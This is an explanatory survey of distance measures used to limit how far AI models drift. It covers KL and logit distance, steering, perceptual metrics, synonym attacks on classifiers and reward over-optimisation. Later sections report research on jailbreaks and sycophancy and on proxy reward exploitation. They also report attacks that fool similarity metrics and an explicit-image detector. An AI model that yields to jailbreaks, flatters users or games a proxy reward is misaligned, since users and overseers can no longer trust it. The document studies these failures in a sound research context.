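In its last step, a language model takes the dot product of its final hidden vector h(x) with a fixed vector g(y) for each token y. The result is the token's logit, and the logits determine the probabilities:

p(y given x) = exp(h(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(h(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Many image classifiers work the same way, with class labels in place of tokens.

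The probabilities depend only on the dot products between hidden vectors and token vectors, so doubling every hidden vector and halving every token vector would not change the probabilities. Two models can therefore have a KL divergence of zero and any feature distance.

Doubling a model's hidden vectors, or applying any other invertible linear map to them, loses no information. Researchers often read a concept out of hidden vectors with a linear probe, a simple classifier that adds up weighted coordinates. A probe retrained on the transformed vectors works as well as before, although the original probe may fail on them. A fair comparison of two models therefore allows for a linear map between their hidden vectors. Such a map always exists if the models have the same number of hidden dimensions, use all of them, and give identical probabilities on every input.

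Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence between two models' output distributions does not ensure that their hidden representations are similar.

Their construction is easiest to follow with four labels and two hidden dimensions. In the first model, the label vectors all have length ρ and point in the four compass directions (cat east, dog north, truck west and ship south). Each image's hidden vector is closest in direction to the vector of its most likely label. The second model swaps the label vectors for truck and ship. It also turns the hidden vectors of truck images from west to south and those of ship images from south to west. Each hidden vector keeps its angle to its own label's vector, so the two models agree on the most likely label for every image.

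No linear map connects the two sets of hidden vectors. Two images on either side of the border between dog and truck are neighbours in the first model but about 90 degrees apart in the second, because only the truck image's vector has rotated. A linear map cannot separate neighbouring points like that.

The models still disagree about the less likely labels. For a truck image whose hidden vector has length 1 and points 10 degrees away from the truck vector, towards dog, the first model's second choice is dog and the second model's is ship. The second choice has a probability of 7.8% when ρ is 3 and one in 2.2 million when ρ is 18. KL divergence weights each label's log-ratio by that label's probability, so the disagreement adds almost nothing to the total when ρ is 18, even though the hidden vectors are the same as when ρ is 3.

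In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, but the mean canonical correlation stayed at about 0.001. Mean canonical correlation is 1 when a linear map connects two sets of vectors and 0 when they have no linear relation.

The evidence from trained models is weaker. Nielsen and colleagues twice trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a two-dimensional hidden representation. In one run, the truck images lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other between automobiles and horses. The mean canonical correlation between the two runs' representations was 0.55. But the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1 nats, so they were not close in the theorem's sense. Two dimensions also leave room for only two neighbours per class. On artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations. A fine-tuned model starts from its reference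 model's representations, so it may well stay closer to them than a separately trained model would, but a KL limit does not guarantee this.

### Distance between logits

A distance that gives unlikely tokens full weight closes this gap. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the logits directly:

d² = E‖z(x) − z′(x)‖₂²

Here z(x) lists one model's logits for input x, shifted to average zero, and z′(x) lists the other's. E is the average over inputs. Suppose two models with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens differ on only one token, which has probability one in a million under the first and one in a trillion under the second. The KL divergence is 0.000013 nats, but the logit distance d is 13.8.

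A small logit distance does guarantee similar representations. For models with m hidden dimensions, the mean canonical correlation is at least

1 − d² / (m · μ)

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits along the direction in which they vary least, ignoring directions in which they cannot vary at all. If a linear probe can read a concept from one model, a small logit distance also limits how badly a new probe can do on the other. And since the KL divergence is never more than d²/2, a limit on logit distance is also a limit on KL.

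Going from KL to logit distance requires a floor under the probabilities. If both models give every token a probability of at least τ, where τ is below 1/3, then

d² ≤ (4 · ln(τ)² / τ) · KL

A KL limit then also bounds representational change, but very loosely. With a probability floor of one in a billion, the bound on d² is 1.7 trillion times the KL divergence, so a divergence of 0.01 nats allows a d² of 17 billion. The floor alone keeps d² below about 21 million for a vocabulary of 50,000, because no token's log-probability can differ by more than ln(10⁹) between the models. The theorem gives a tighter bound than this only when the KL divergence is below about 0.0000125 nats. A higher floor would tighten the theorem's bound, but with 50,000 tokens the floor can't exceed 0.00002, because the probabilities must add up to one. Nielsen and colleagues also show that the bound's dependence on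 τ is close to the best possible.

They tested the practical consequences with distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's outputs. The teacher classified artificial bird images into 33 classes, and its hidden vectors also encoded 33 attributes, such as crest colour. They then checked how well linear probes could read the attributes from each student, a task where guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

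| Model | Correct class | Correct attribute | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

The student trained on KL matched the teacher's accuracy on classes but lost almost all the attribute information that the probes could recover. This result compares training objectives and doesn't isolate the effect of closeness in KL, because the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL. If a teacher's logits for unlikely labels are mostly noise, a student trained on logits learns the noise. The researchers have not yet tested training on logits with language models.

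### From hidden steps to output changes

The effect of a change in a hidden vector depends on its direction. Suppose a model is about to complete the advice on the tablets with either "with food" or "without food", treated here as single tokens. The logit of "with food" minus the logit of "without food" is 20 times the first hidden coordinate, which starts at zero, so each answer has a probability of 50%. A step of 0.2 along the first coordinate raises the gap to 4 and the probability of "with food" to 98%. A step of 0.2 along the second coordinate covers the same feature distance but leaves the gap and both probabilities unchanged.

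The Fisher metric converts small hidden steps into KL divergence. For a step s in the final hidden vector,

KL(new ‖ old) ≈ ½ · sᵀFs, where F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

The rows of W are the token vectors, and p lists the old probabilities. The formula equals half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its old probability. A step that raises every logit by the same amount therefore gives zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Small changes in the logits of very unlikely tokens add almost nothing, as in KL itself.

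The approximation is accurate only for small steps. In the tablet example, a step of 0.01 along the first coordinate has an estimated KL of 0.005 nats and an exact KL of 0.00498. For the step of 0.2, the estimate is 2 nats and the exact figure is 0.60. The estimate can also be too low. If the first coordinate starts at 0.5, "with food" has a probability of 99.995%. Moving the coordinate back to zero makes the two answers equally likely. The exact KL for that move is 4.3 nats, but the Fisher estimate is 0.0023. A developer who relied on the estimate would miss a large change in a confident answer.

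Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, give a bound that holds for steps of any size:

KL(new ‖ old) ≤ ½‖Ws‖₂² ≤ ½σ²‖s‖₂²

where σ is the most that W can stretch a vector of length 1. In the tablet example, if the two logits move equally in opposite directions, σ² is 200, and keeping the step below 0.01 guarantees a KL of at most 0.01 nats. Close representations therefore do imply close outputs, provided that the vectors come from the final layer, W stays fixed and the limit is tight enough for that W. The guarantee covers one token. Over a whole response, the divergences add up, and a step in an earlier layer passes through the rest of the network before it reaches W.

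### Steering with the Fisher metric

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its activations as it generates text, without retraining it. MISVO, a method by Entesari and colleagues, adds a separate vector to the final hidden state at each position in the response. It generates a batch of responses, scores them with a reward model, adjusts the vectors to increase the reward, and repeats. A penalty based on the Fisher metric discourages steps that would change the model's output probabilities a lot. The software estimates this metric only once, from the first batch, before any steering.

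The researchers compared penalties on 100 prompts with LFM2.5-1.2B, a small language model. The table includes AISP, an earlier steering method that tries random changes and favours those with high rewards. Rewards in the table are for the best response found during the search, and lengths are for all the steering vectors taken together.

| Method | Reward | Length of steering | KL divergence (nats) |
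|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty (MISVO) | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Penalty on KL itself | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |

Across methods, the length of the steering predicted divergence poorly. AISP's steering was 5.5 times as long as steering without a penalty, but its KL divergence was less than twice as large. The Fisher penalty gave the highest reward in this comparison. In the wider tests, MISVO had the highest mean reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, including one tie with best-of-n.

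The table's comparison with the length penalty doesn't show which penalty earns more reward at the same KL. The length penalty kept the vectors so short that the model hardly changed, and a weaker setting might have done better.

The change of 47.5 nats is also large compared with that from best-of-256 sampling, which earned a reward of 8.89 in the same test with a KL of at most 4.5 nats. The steering figures come from text that the unsteered model wrote, so they leave out any divergence that builds up as the steered model generates its own text. The same reward model both guided the search and scored the results. The evaluation also measured repetition and the cosine similarity between prompt and response, but neither would reliably reveal a reversal of meaning.

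### Cosine similarity and arbitrary scaling

Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length but depends on the relative sizes of its coordinates, which training may leave undetermined. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies recommendation systems that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by 10 leaves all the predictions unchanged, but it can change the cosine similarity between two items.

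However, the cosine similarity between two items can change completely while the system's recommendations stay the same. For example, items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Dividing the second coordinate by 10 moves them to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a similarity of 0.98. Dividing the first coordinate by 10 instead gives −0.98.

The training objective determines whether this freedom remains. Steck and colleagues analysed a common objective that penalises only the product of the user and item vectors. All the rescaled versions are then equally good solutions. In the extreme case of as many dimensions as items, one solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. A second objective penalises the user and item vectors separately, which fixes the scaling and makes the cosines unique. It remains open whether those cosines best reflect similarity of meaning.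 The proofs cover only linear models, but Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because training restrains different layers in different ways.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but attributes it to the training objective rather than to cosine similarity. If training holds every embedding to length 1, as many modern methods for text and images do, rescaling a coordinate generally breaks that constraint. Normalising the vectors after training does not fix the problem, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected their directions.

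Bouhsine's proof has a gap. Rescaling alone can move the two items above, once shortened to length 1, to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). This keeps their lengths at 1 but raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.5. With many varied items, no single rescaling can preserve every length, so the argument holds in most realistic cases.

A developer can also test whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given text encoder, using a simple check from *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026). But fixing the scaling solves only part of the problem, because even a well-determined cosine can be high for two sentences with opposite meanings.

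### Matching activations across prompts

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested whether bringing activations closer together changes behaviour in the intended way. Each pair of prompts consisted of a plain request and the same request with something added that should make no difference. The addition could be the user's preference for a wrong answer, which a sycophantic model would go along with, or a jailbreak, such as a role-play designed to get around a refusal.

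Activation consistency training (ACT) penalises the squared L2 distance between the model's activations on the altered prompt and the original model's activations on the plain one. It averages this distance over all layers, but only over the text the two prompts share at the end. Unlike a feature-distance penalty, which compares two models on the same input, ACT compares activations on different inputs that should lead to the same answer. The alternative, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), matches outputs by training the model to answer the altered prompt as it first answered the plain one.

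Before training anything, the researchers simulated a distance of zero by copying activations from the plain prompt into the run on the altered prompt. Google's Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy 49% of the time without copying, 65% when they copied one layer and 86% when they copied all layers. The activations evidently carried much of the user's influence. Training the same model with ACT achieved less than copying, reaching 64%.

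ACT and BCT did about equally well on sycophancy across five models, but BCT did much better on jailbreaks. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over two tests of harmful requests and two of harmless requests that look harmful.

| What training matched | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activations (ACT) | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Outputs (BCT) | 5.7% | 75.5% |
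| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

On one of the harmful sets, BCT cut the success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests, although the researchers chose settings to balance the two goals, and the model would have refused fewer with a milder setting. Adding ACT to BCT made little difference, possibly because the output term dominated the training.

Irpan and colleagues also tracked both distances while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. BCT moved the activations on the two prompts further apart while teaching the model to answer them alike. ACT brought the activations closer together without meaningfully improving the match to the target answers. Both methods reduced sycophancy, so neither distance was a reliable proxy for the other or for the behaviour.

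ACT may have done worse on jailbreaks partly because it compares only the prompts' shared ending, which can be very short when an attacker adds text at the end. Neither method distinguishes good behaviour from bad, so the training set included only prompts that the model already handled safely in their plain form. Otherwise, the same training could have made the model consistently unsafe.

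## Human judgements of image and text distances

A distance between pixels or embeddings can limit semantic drift only if it tracks what people see in an image or understand from a text. Ordinary L2 distance can do this badly for images. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) altered a picture of a tennis ball. An almost imperceptible change had an L2 length of 24.3, while a change that removed the ball measured only 23.2. After the removal the right label is "strawberry", although they concede that the case is ambiguous because the picture contains two objects.

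Removing a small object from an image changes few pixels, so the L2 distance is small. In a 224 by 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 45 by 45 patch by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of about 23. That could hide an object filling 4% of the image. The same distance spread evenly over the whole image changes each value by only 0.06.

### Small changes that people relabel

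Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for changes that stay within a norm limit but alter what people see. They worked with MNIST's handwritten digits, the only image task on which researchers had trained classifiers to withstand large changes. Their automated method has three steps:

1. Take a test digit, say an 8, and collect training images of other digits.
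2. Rotate, shift and resize those images in ways that keep their labels, and pick the result closest to the 8.
3. Move the 8 towards that target as far as the limit allows.

Under an L-infinity limit of 0.4, each pixel's value can change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also used the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels. For L0, they copied over only the clusters of pixels that seemed to turn one digit into the other. One researcher also edited 50 images by hand in a simple pixel editor.

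Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An altered image counted as relabelled if at least 70% of its judges agreed on the same new digit. The judges relabelled 21% of the automated images at an L-infinity limit of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. They relabelled 26% and 88% of the hand-made images at the same limits. They also relabelled 55% of the images made by the L0 method, and those relabelled images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels. The judges were reliable on unaltered digits, agreeing unanimously on 98 of 100.

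These images expose a problem with a provable defence against such changes. For at least 87% of test digits, its developers had proved that no L-infinity change of up to 0.4 could alter the classifier's correct answer. On the 100 automated images at that limit, the classifier kept the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof. But it agreed with people on only about 60% of them (Tramèr and colleagues give both 60% and 63%), and on 12% of the hand-made ones. The 63% and 12% are exactly the shares of images that people had not relabelled, so the classifier seems to have kept giving the original label whatever the image now showed. The proof was correct, but it assumed that changes within the limit never altered an image's meaning.

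On the images that people relabelled, the undefended network matched the new label more often than every robust model in the comparison. At a limit of 0.3, it matched 33% of the time, while a network trained to withstand changes of that size never did. At 0.4, it matched 51% of the time and a defence called Binary-ABS matched 8%, although Binary-ABS has 60% accuracy under attack at the same limit on the standard test. These samples are small, since people relabelled only 21 of the automated images at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4.

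### Too sensitive or too invariant

The adversarial examples discussed earlier exploit a classifier that is too sensitive, so its output changes even though the meaning hasn't. The relabelled digits exploit one that is too invariant, so its output stays the same even though the meaning has changed.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a norm limit can force a choice between the two. Let ε* be the length of the smallest change to an image that makes people give it a different label. Suppose that another image with the original label lies farther away than ε*. A developer now trains a classifier to give one answer to everything within a radius ε of the original:

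- If ε is smaller than ε*, the requirement does not cover the farther image, and the classifier may get it wrong.
- If ε is larger than ε*, the requirement also covers the image that people relabel, and a classifier that meets the requirement must get that image wrong.

With the tennis ball, any radius large enough to include the imperceptible change also includes the removal of the ball.

The conflict disappears if the distance always puts images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. But building such a distance is as hard as solving the labelling task, because one could then label any image by finding the nearest labelled example. Many closeness constraints can meet a weaker standard. They keep meaning fixed near one image if no change within the radius alters its label, and a small radius may achieve that. However, the classifier then gets no protection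 from larger changes that preserve the label. In the experiments, even classifiers trained against L-infinity changes below 0.1 were more invariant to meaningful changes than an undefended classifier.

Excessive invariance can go unnoticed because it need not lower ordinary test scores. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, even though it should have little to do with it, and pixel changes of up to 0.4 don't affect this feature much. A classifier that relies on such a feature can therefore be accurate and robust on the test set. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a simpler case, a classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white. Since most MNIST pixels are near one extreme, changes of nearly 0.5 rarely affect the result, but two images that people read as a 1 and a 4 can become identical after the conversion.

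Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made classifiers agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

Evidence from photographs is more limited. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which an L-infinity change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. These changes are about two and three times the common limit of 8/255, though some defences aim to withstand 32/255.

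Instead of using a norm, researchers can ask people directly. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar describe software that generates a small group of altered images, lets a person pick those that look most like the original, and builds the next group from the choices. It took about ten questions to find an image that the classifier got wrong. The method also worked on networks trained to withstand L-infinity changes. Different people made similar choices, but these could differ from a ranking by the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes. Asking people at every step is too slow for most training, so researchers have tried to teach networks to imitate people's choices.

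### Metrics trained on human choices

A perceptual metric is a formula or trained network meant to score image similarity as people do. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced the best-known one, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS). LPIPS runs two images through a network already trained on another task, usually classification, and compares the activations each produces at several layers. It combines the differences into one distance using learned weights.

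The weights are trained on human choices in a two-choice test. People see a small reference image and two distorted versions of it, and pick the version closer to the reference. Training adjusts the weights so that the chosen version gets the smaller distance. The data set, BAPPS, contains about 484,000 human judgements, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). Its distortions include traditional ones, artefacts of neural networks, and the output of real programs for tasks such as deblurring and colourisation. In a second test, people judge whether two images look the same or different, which is closer to what a limit on visible change requires.

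LPIPS matches human judgements more often than older formulas do. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) found that one version of LPIPS agreed with human judges 69.8% of the time on 36,344 BAPPS comparisons, against 63.2% for L2 distance. Guessing would score 50%, and no metric could score 100% because the judges often disagreed. On the 12,227 comparisons where all five judges made the same choice, LPIPS agreed with them 92.4% of the time and L2 79.7%.

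BAPPS tests distortions of one small patch, so it reveals little about whether two different pictures show similar things. DreamSim, a later metric, was trained on NIGHTS, a data set of high-resolution synthetic images that differ in features such as pose, perspective, colour, shape and number of objects. DreamSim joins the embeddings of three networks and fine-tunes them on human choices. Two of the networks are versions of CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, report that this fine-tuning raised agreement with people on NIGHTS from 90.8% to 96.2%.

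High agreement on one test may not carry over to another. *CLPIPS* (2026) cites a finding that existing metrics agree only moderately with human rankings when people use prompts to recreate an image. A single scale cannot reflect that one person cares most about colour and another about composition. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) notes that a metric's perceptual performance can fall as the classification accuracy of its underlying network rises.

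### Reversing a metric's ranking

Ghildyal and Liu tested whether small changes to an image could overturn these metrics' judgements on the comparisons where all five people had agreed. They took the distorted image that a metric scored as closer to the reference and altered it until the metric scored the other as closer. One attack used the metric's gradients to adjust many pixels over 30 small steps, changing no value by more than about 4/255. Another changed a single pixel and needed only the metric's scores.

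The table shows agreement with people before any attack, and then the share of correct rankings that each attack reversed.

| Metric | Agreement, all comparisons | Agreement, unanimous comparisons | Reversed by gradient attack | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 63.2% | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM, an older formula | 63.1% | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR, a trained network | 66.5% | 83.3% | 100% | 31% |
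| DISTS, a trained network | 68.9% | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |
| LPIPS, VGG version | 68.1% | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet version | 69.8% | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |

The AlexNet version of LPIPS agreed most with human judgements, but its rankings were among the easiest to overturn. DISTS was nearly as accurate and resisted the gradient attack best, so greater accuracy doesn't always come with greater fragility. However, one-pixel changes still overturned two-thirds of DISTS's correct rankings.

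People would presumably have kept their original choices, but Ghildyal and Liu did not ask them. They judged by eye that the changes were imperceptible. For a third attack, which shifts pixels slightly instead of recolouring them, they also cite an earlier study in which people could not tell the altered images from the originals.

An attacker may be able to fool a metric without access to it. The researchers shifted pixels to make 2,726 images that reversed LPIPS's ranking, and added a gradient attack on LPIPS. When tested on other metrics, these images reversed 12% of the comparisons that L2 had ranked correctly, 33% of those for DISTS and 43% of those for the VGG version of LPIPS.

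For a closeness constraint, an attack that makes a less similar image score as closer is more worrying than one that raises the distance of a similar image, which produces a false alarm. The more worrying attack reversed 60% of the correct rankings made by the AlexNet version of LPIPS. This weakness matters in practice because some earlier work had used LPIPS to limit how far an attacker may alter an image. However, the test doesn't show that a completely different picture can pass as the original, since the attack only had to bring one distorted patch closer than another.

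The success rate also depends on how clear the comparison is. With larger images, the gradient attack reversed 3.7% of DISTS's correct rankings in one data set and 87% in another. The first set included only pairs where more than 85% of people preferred the same image, which probably left wider gaps between the two images' distances from the reference.

### Metrics trained to resist attack

Croce and colleagues built more robust metrics by training CLIP to withstand altered images before any training on human choices. They changed each pixel value in a photograph by up to 4/255, choosing the most damaging changes. One version of the training keeps the embedding of the altered image close to the original model's embedding of the unaltered one. Another uses image labels to train the network to classify altered images correctly. The metric is based on the cosine similarity between two images'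 embeddings.

The table compares the metrics before and after an attack of the same size on the reference image. The robust CLIP figures are for the version trained with labels.

| Metric | NIGHTS, unaltered | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, unaltered | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| Robust version of LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
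| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

DreamSim's near-perfect agreement with human judgements fell almost to zero under attack, while the best robust CLIP metric lost less than eight percentage points. LipSim has a proof that small L2 changes to its input cannot change its output much, but in this test it was less accurate and easier to attack.

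Robust training also improved CLIP's agreement with human judgements on unaltered images, from 87.2% to 92.3% on NIGHTS, although such training normally lowers accuracy. Croce and colleagues suggest that it suppresses features people don't use, which fits the idea that some of a network's sensitivity is irrelevant to perception. The result also shows that robustness and human agreement can improve together when the changes are small.

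On BAPPS, though, even the best robust metric was right only about 30% of the time under attack, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Many BAPPS distortions are subtle, so a small change to the reference can change the metric's answer. The evaluation also tests only for excessive sensitivity. Testing for excessive invariance would require making small changes that people notice and checking whether the metric responds to them, as Tramèr and colleagues did for classifiers. The risk of excessive invariance is probably low at 4/255, but it would grow with the size of the changes used in training.

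The researchers also used the metrics to detect sexually explicit images, giving each new image the label of the nearest of 1,500 labelled ones. DreamSim caught 95.6% of explicit images, but only 5.4% after changes of up to 8/255. For a robust CLIP metric, the detection rate fell from 92.2% to 75.0%. Tuning that metric on NIGHTS raised its agreement with human choices there but lowered its detection of unaltered explicit images to 85.0%. Human choices about pose and colour evidently aren't a complete guide to which similarities matter for another task.

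### Synonyms that change the meaning

Text has no equivalent of an invisible pixel change, because a reader can see every altered word, so researchers limit embedding distances instead. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. To preserve meaning, TextFooler required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the embeddings of the old and new words, and GeneticAttack used a threshold of 0.75. The word embeddings came from a method designed to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart. TextFooler also compared embeddings of the whole text.

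For each attack and data set, ten judges rated each of 100 altered texts on whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both well below 4, which meant "agree". For example, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In another altered text, a film that was "hardly memorable" became "just memorable".

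*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), the paper that introduced TextFooler, had reported much better ratings. Its judges scored each altered text as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), averaging 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for an entailment task. The film-review ratings came from attacks on a different classifier, which may explain part of the gap. Morris and colleagues also warn that the wording of the question matters, because people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Frias found a similar effect in embeddings, so human similarity ratings can share the fault they are meant to detect.

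To find better thresholds, Morris and colleagues asked people to judge pairs of words and then whole passages produced under increasingly strict limits. On average, judges agreed that meaning survived when similarity was at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement and 0.98 between the original and altered sentences. They applied both thresholds to TextFooler and added a grammar checker. The table shows the results against BERT, a language model fine-tuned for each task. Attack success is the share of texts for which the attack found an altered version that changed BERT's answer.

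| Data set | Meaning rating, old limits | Meaning rating, new limits | Attack success, old limits | Attack success, new limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI entailment | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI entailment | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Attack success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The grammar checker contributed little to this drop, since removing it raised success by less than two points on every data set. Removing the word threshold raised success to between 53% and 87%, and removing the sentence threshold raised it to between 23% and 45%.

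Much of the classifiers' apparent weakness therefore came from a loose definition of "same meaning". A classifier is right to change its answer if an attack turns a positive review into a negative one. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a separate evaluation, also found that most attack methods fail to preserve the original label properly.

The fall in attack success does not measure how many of the rejected texts had changed meaning, because stricter limits also exclude harmless substitutions, which the researchers didn't count. Their judges also often disagreed. At the new sentence threshold, an average of only 5.6 out of 10 judges gave the most common answer to a question. The 0.98 threshold thus describes average opinion about synonym swaps, measured with one encoder, and individual texts above it may still have changed meaning.

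### Statements and their negations

Synonym swaps can produce something close to a negation. In a review's phrase about why a romance was "impossible", TextFooler replaced that word with "conceivable", and the pair passed the old word threshold. The attack on that review failed under the new limits.

However, negating a sentence often means adding "not" without swapping any words. The word threshold then has nothing to compare, so only the sentence embedding can catch the change. The human-matched threshold of 0.98 might not help, since the negated sentence about research grants mentioned earlier scored exactly 0.98, though with a different encoder.

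A stricter threshold cannot solve the problem when a reversal scores higher than a faithful paraphrase, because any threshold that rejects the reversal also rejects the paraphrase. In Frias's comparisons with natural differences in wording, the reversal always scored higher. The digits and the tennis ball pose the same difficulty, since a change that matters can be smaller than one that doesn't.

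### Average agreement under search

A metric can match human judgements well on average and still fail on the examples a search finds. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) reports that scores from a sentence encoder were consistent with human ratings in a comparison of three attack methods. People judged TextFooler's sentences closest to the originals. The comparison averages over dozens of sentences for each method, so a few sentences with reversed meanings but high scores would hardly affect it.

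A search can find the few edits that a metric misjudges. Suppose a metric wrongly rates 1% of meaning-changing edits as close, and that its errors are independent. Among 500 such edits, there is a 99.3% chance of at least one error. An attacker with the metric's gradients doesn't have to search at random. Better human data can lower the error rate, as it did for LPIPS and DreamSim, but DreamSim's fall from 96.2% to 0.5% shows that average agreement is a poor guide to the remaining errors.

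Training under a closeness constraint is also a search, but for higher reward rather than for flaws in the metric. It will exploit a flaw only if the model comes across it and exploiting it raises the reward. TextFooler shows how easily pursuing another goal can exploit a flaw. It was designed to change a classifier's answer, and changing the sentiment of the text was an effective way to do that while staying within the embedding threshold. A training penalty based on token embeddings could fail in the same way if the reward favoured a change of meaning that kept the embeddings close.

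## Reward training under a KL limit

The proofs about KL divergence bound how much a model could change under a given limit. Experiments show how much it does change during reward training, and whether the change improves or damages its answers.

### Over-optimisation curves

Over-optimisation is expensive to study with human raters, since small differences in quality take a great many ratings to detect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by letting a large reward model stand in for people:

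1. The "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, compared pairs of responses. Its score counted as true quality by definition.
2. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised a language model for a proxy's score, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, they recorded both scores.

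The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

- d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n sampling
- d · (α − β · ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data for each proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for instance, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 responses. The average gold score is then 1 standard deviation above the starting model's. Picking the best of 22,000 raises the KL divergence to 9 nats and reduces the gain to 0.75 standard deviations.

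Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Their formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near zero KL, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies and more data both reduced over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

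Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers. Random error in the proxy doesn't explain the fall, because normally distributed error that is independent of quality only slows the gains.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the penalised models reached a higher proxy score at any given KL divergence, but their gold scores were no better. The penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, much as early stopping would. A developer who saw only the proxy score would overestimate how much the penalty helped. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on the training settings. They also could not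 explain why PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

So for one proxy and one training method, KL divergence predicts quality well, and a KL limit set where quality peaks would prevent the decline. But finding that peak requires the gold score, which developers normally don't have.

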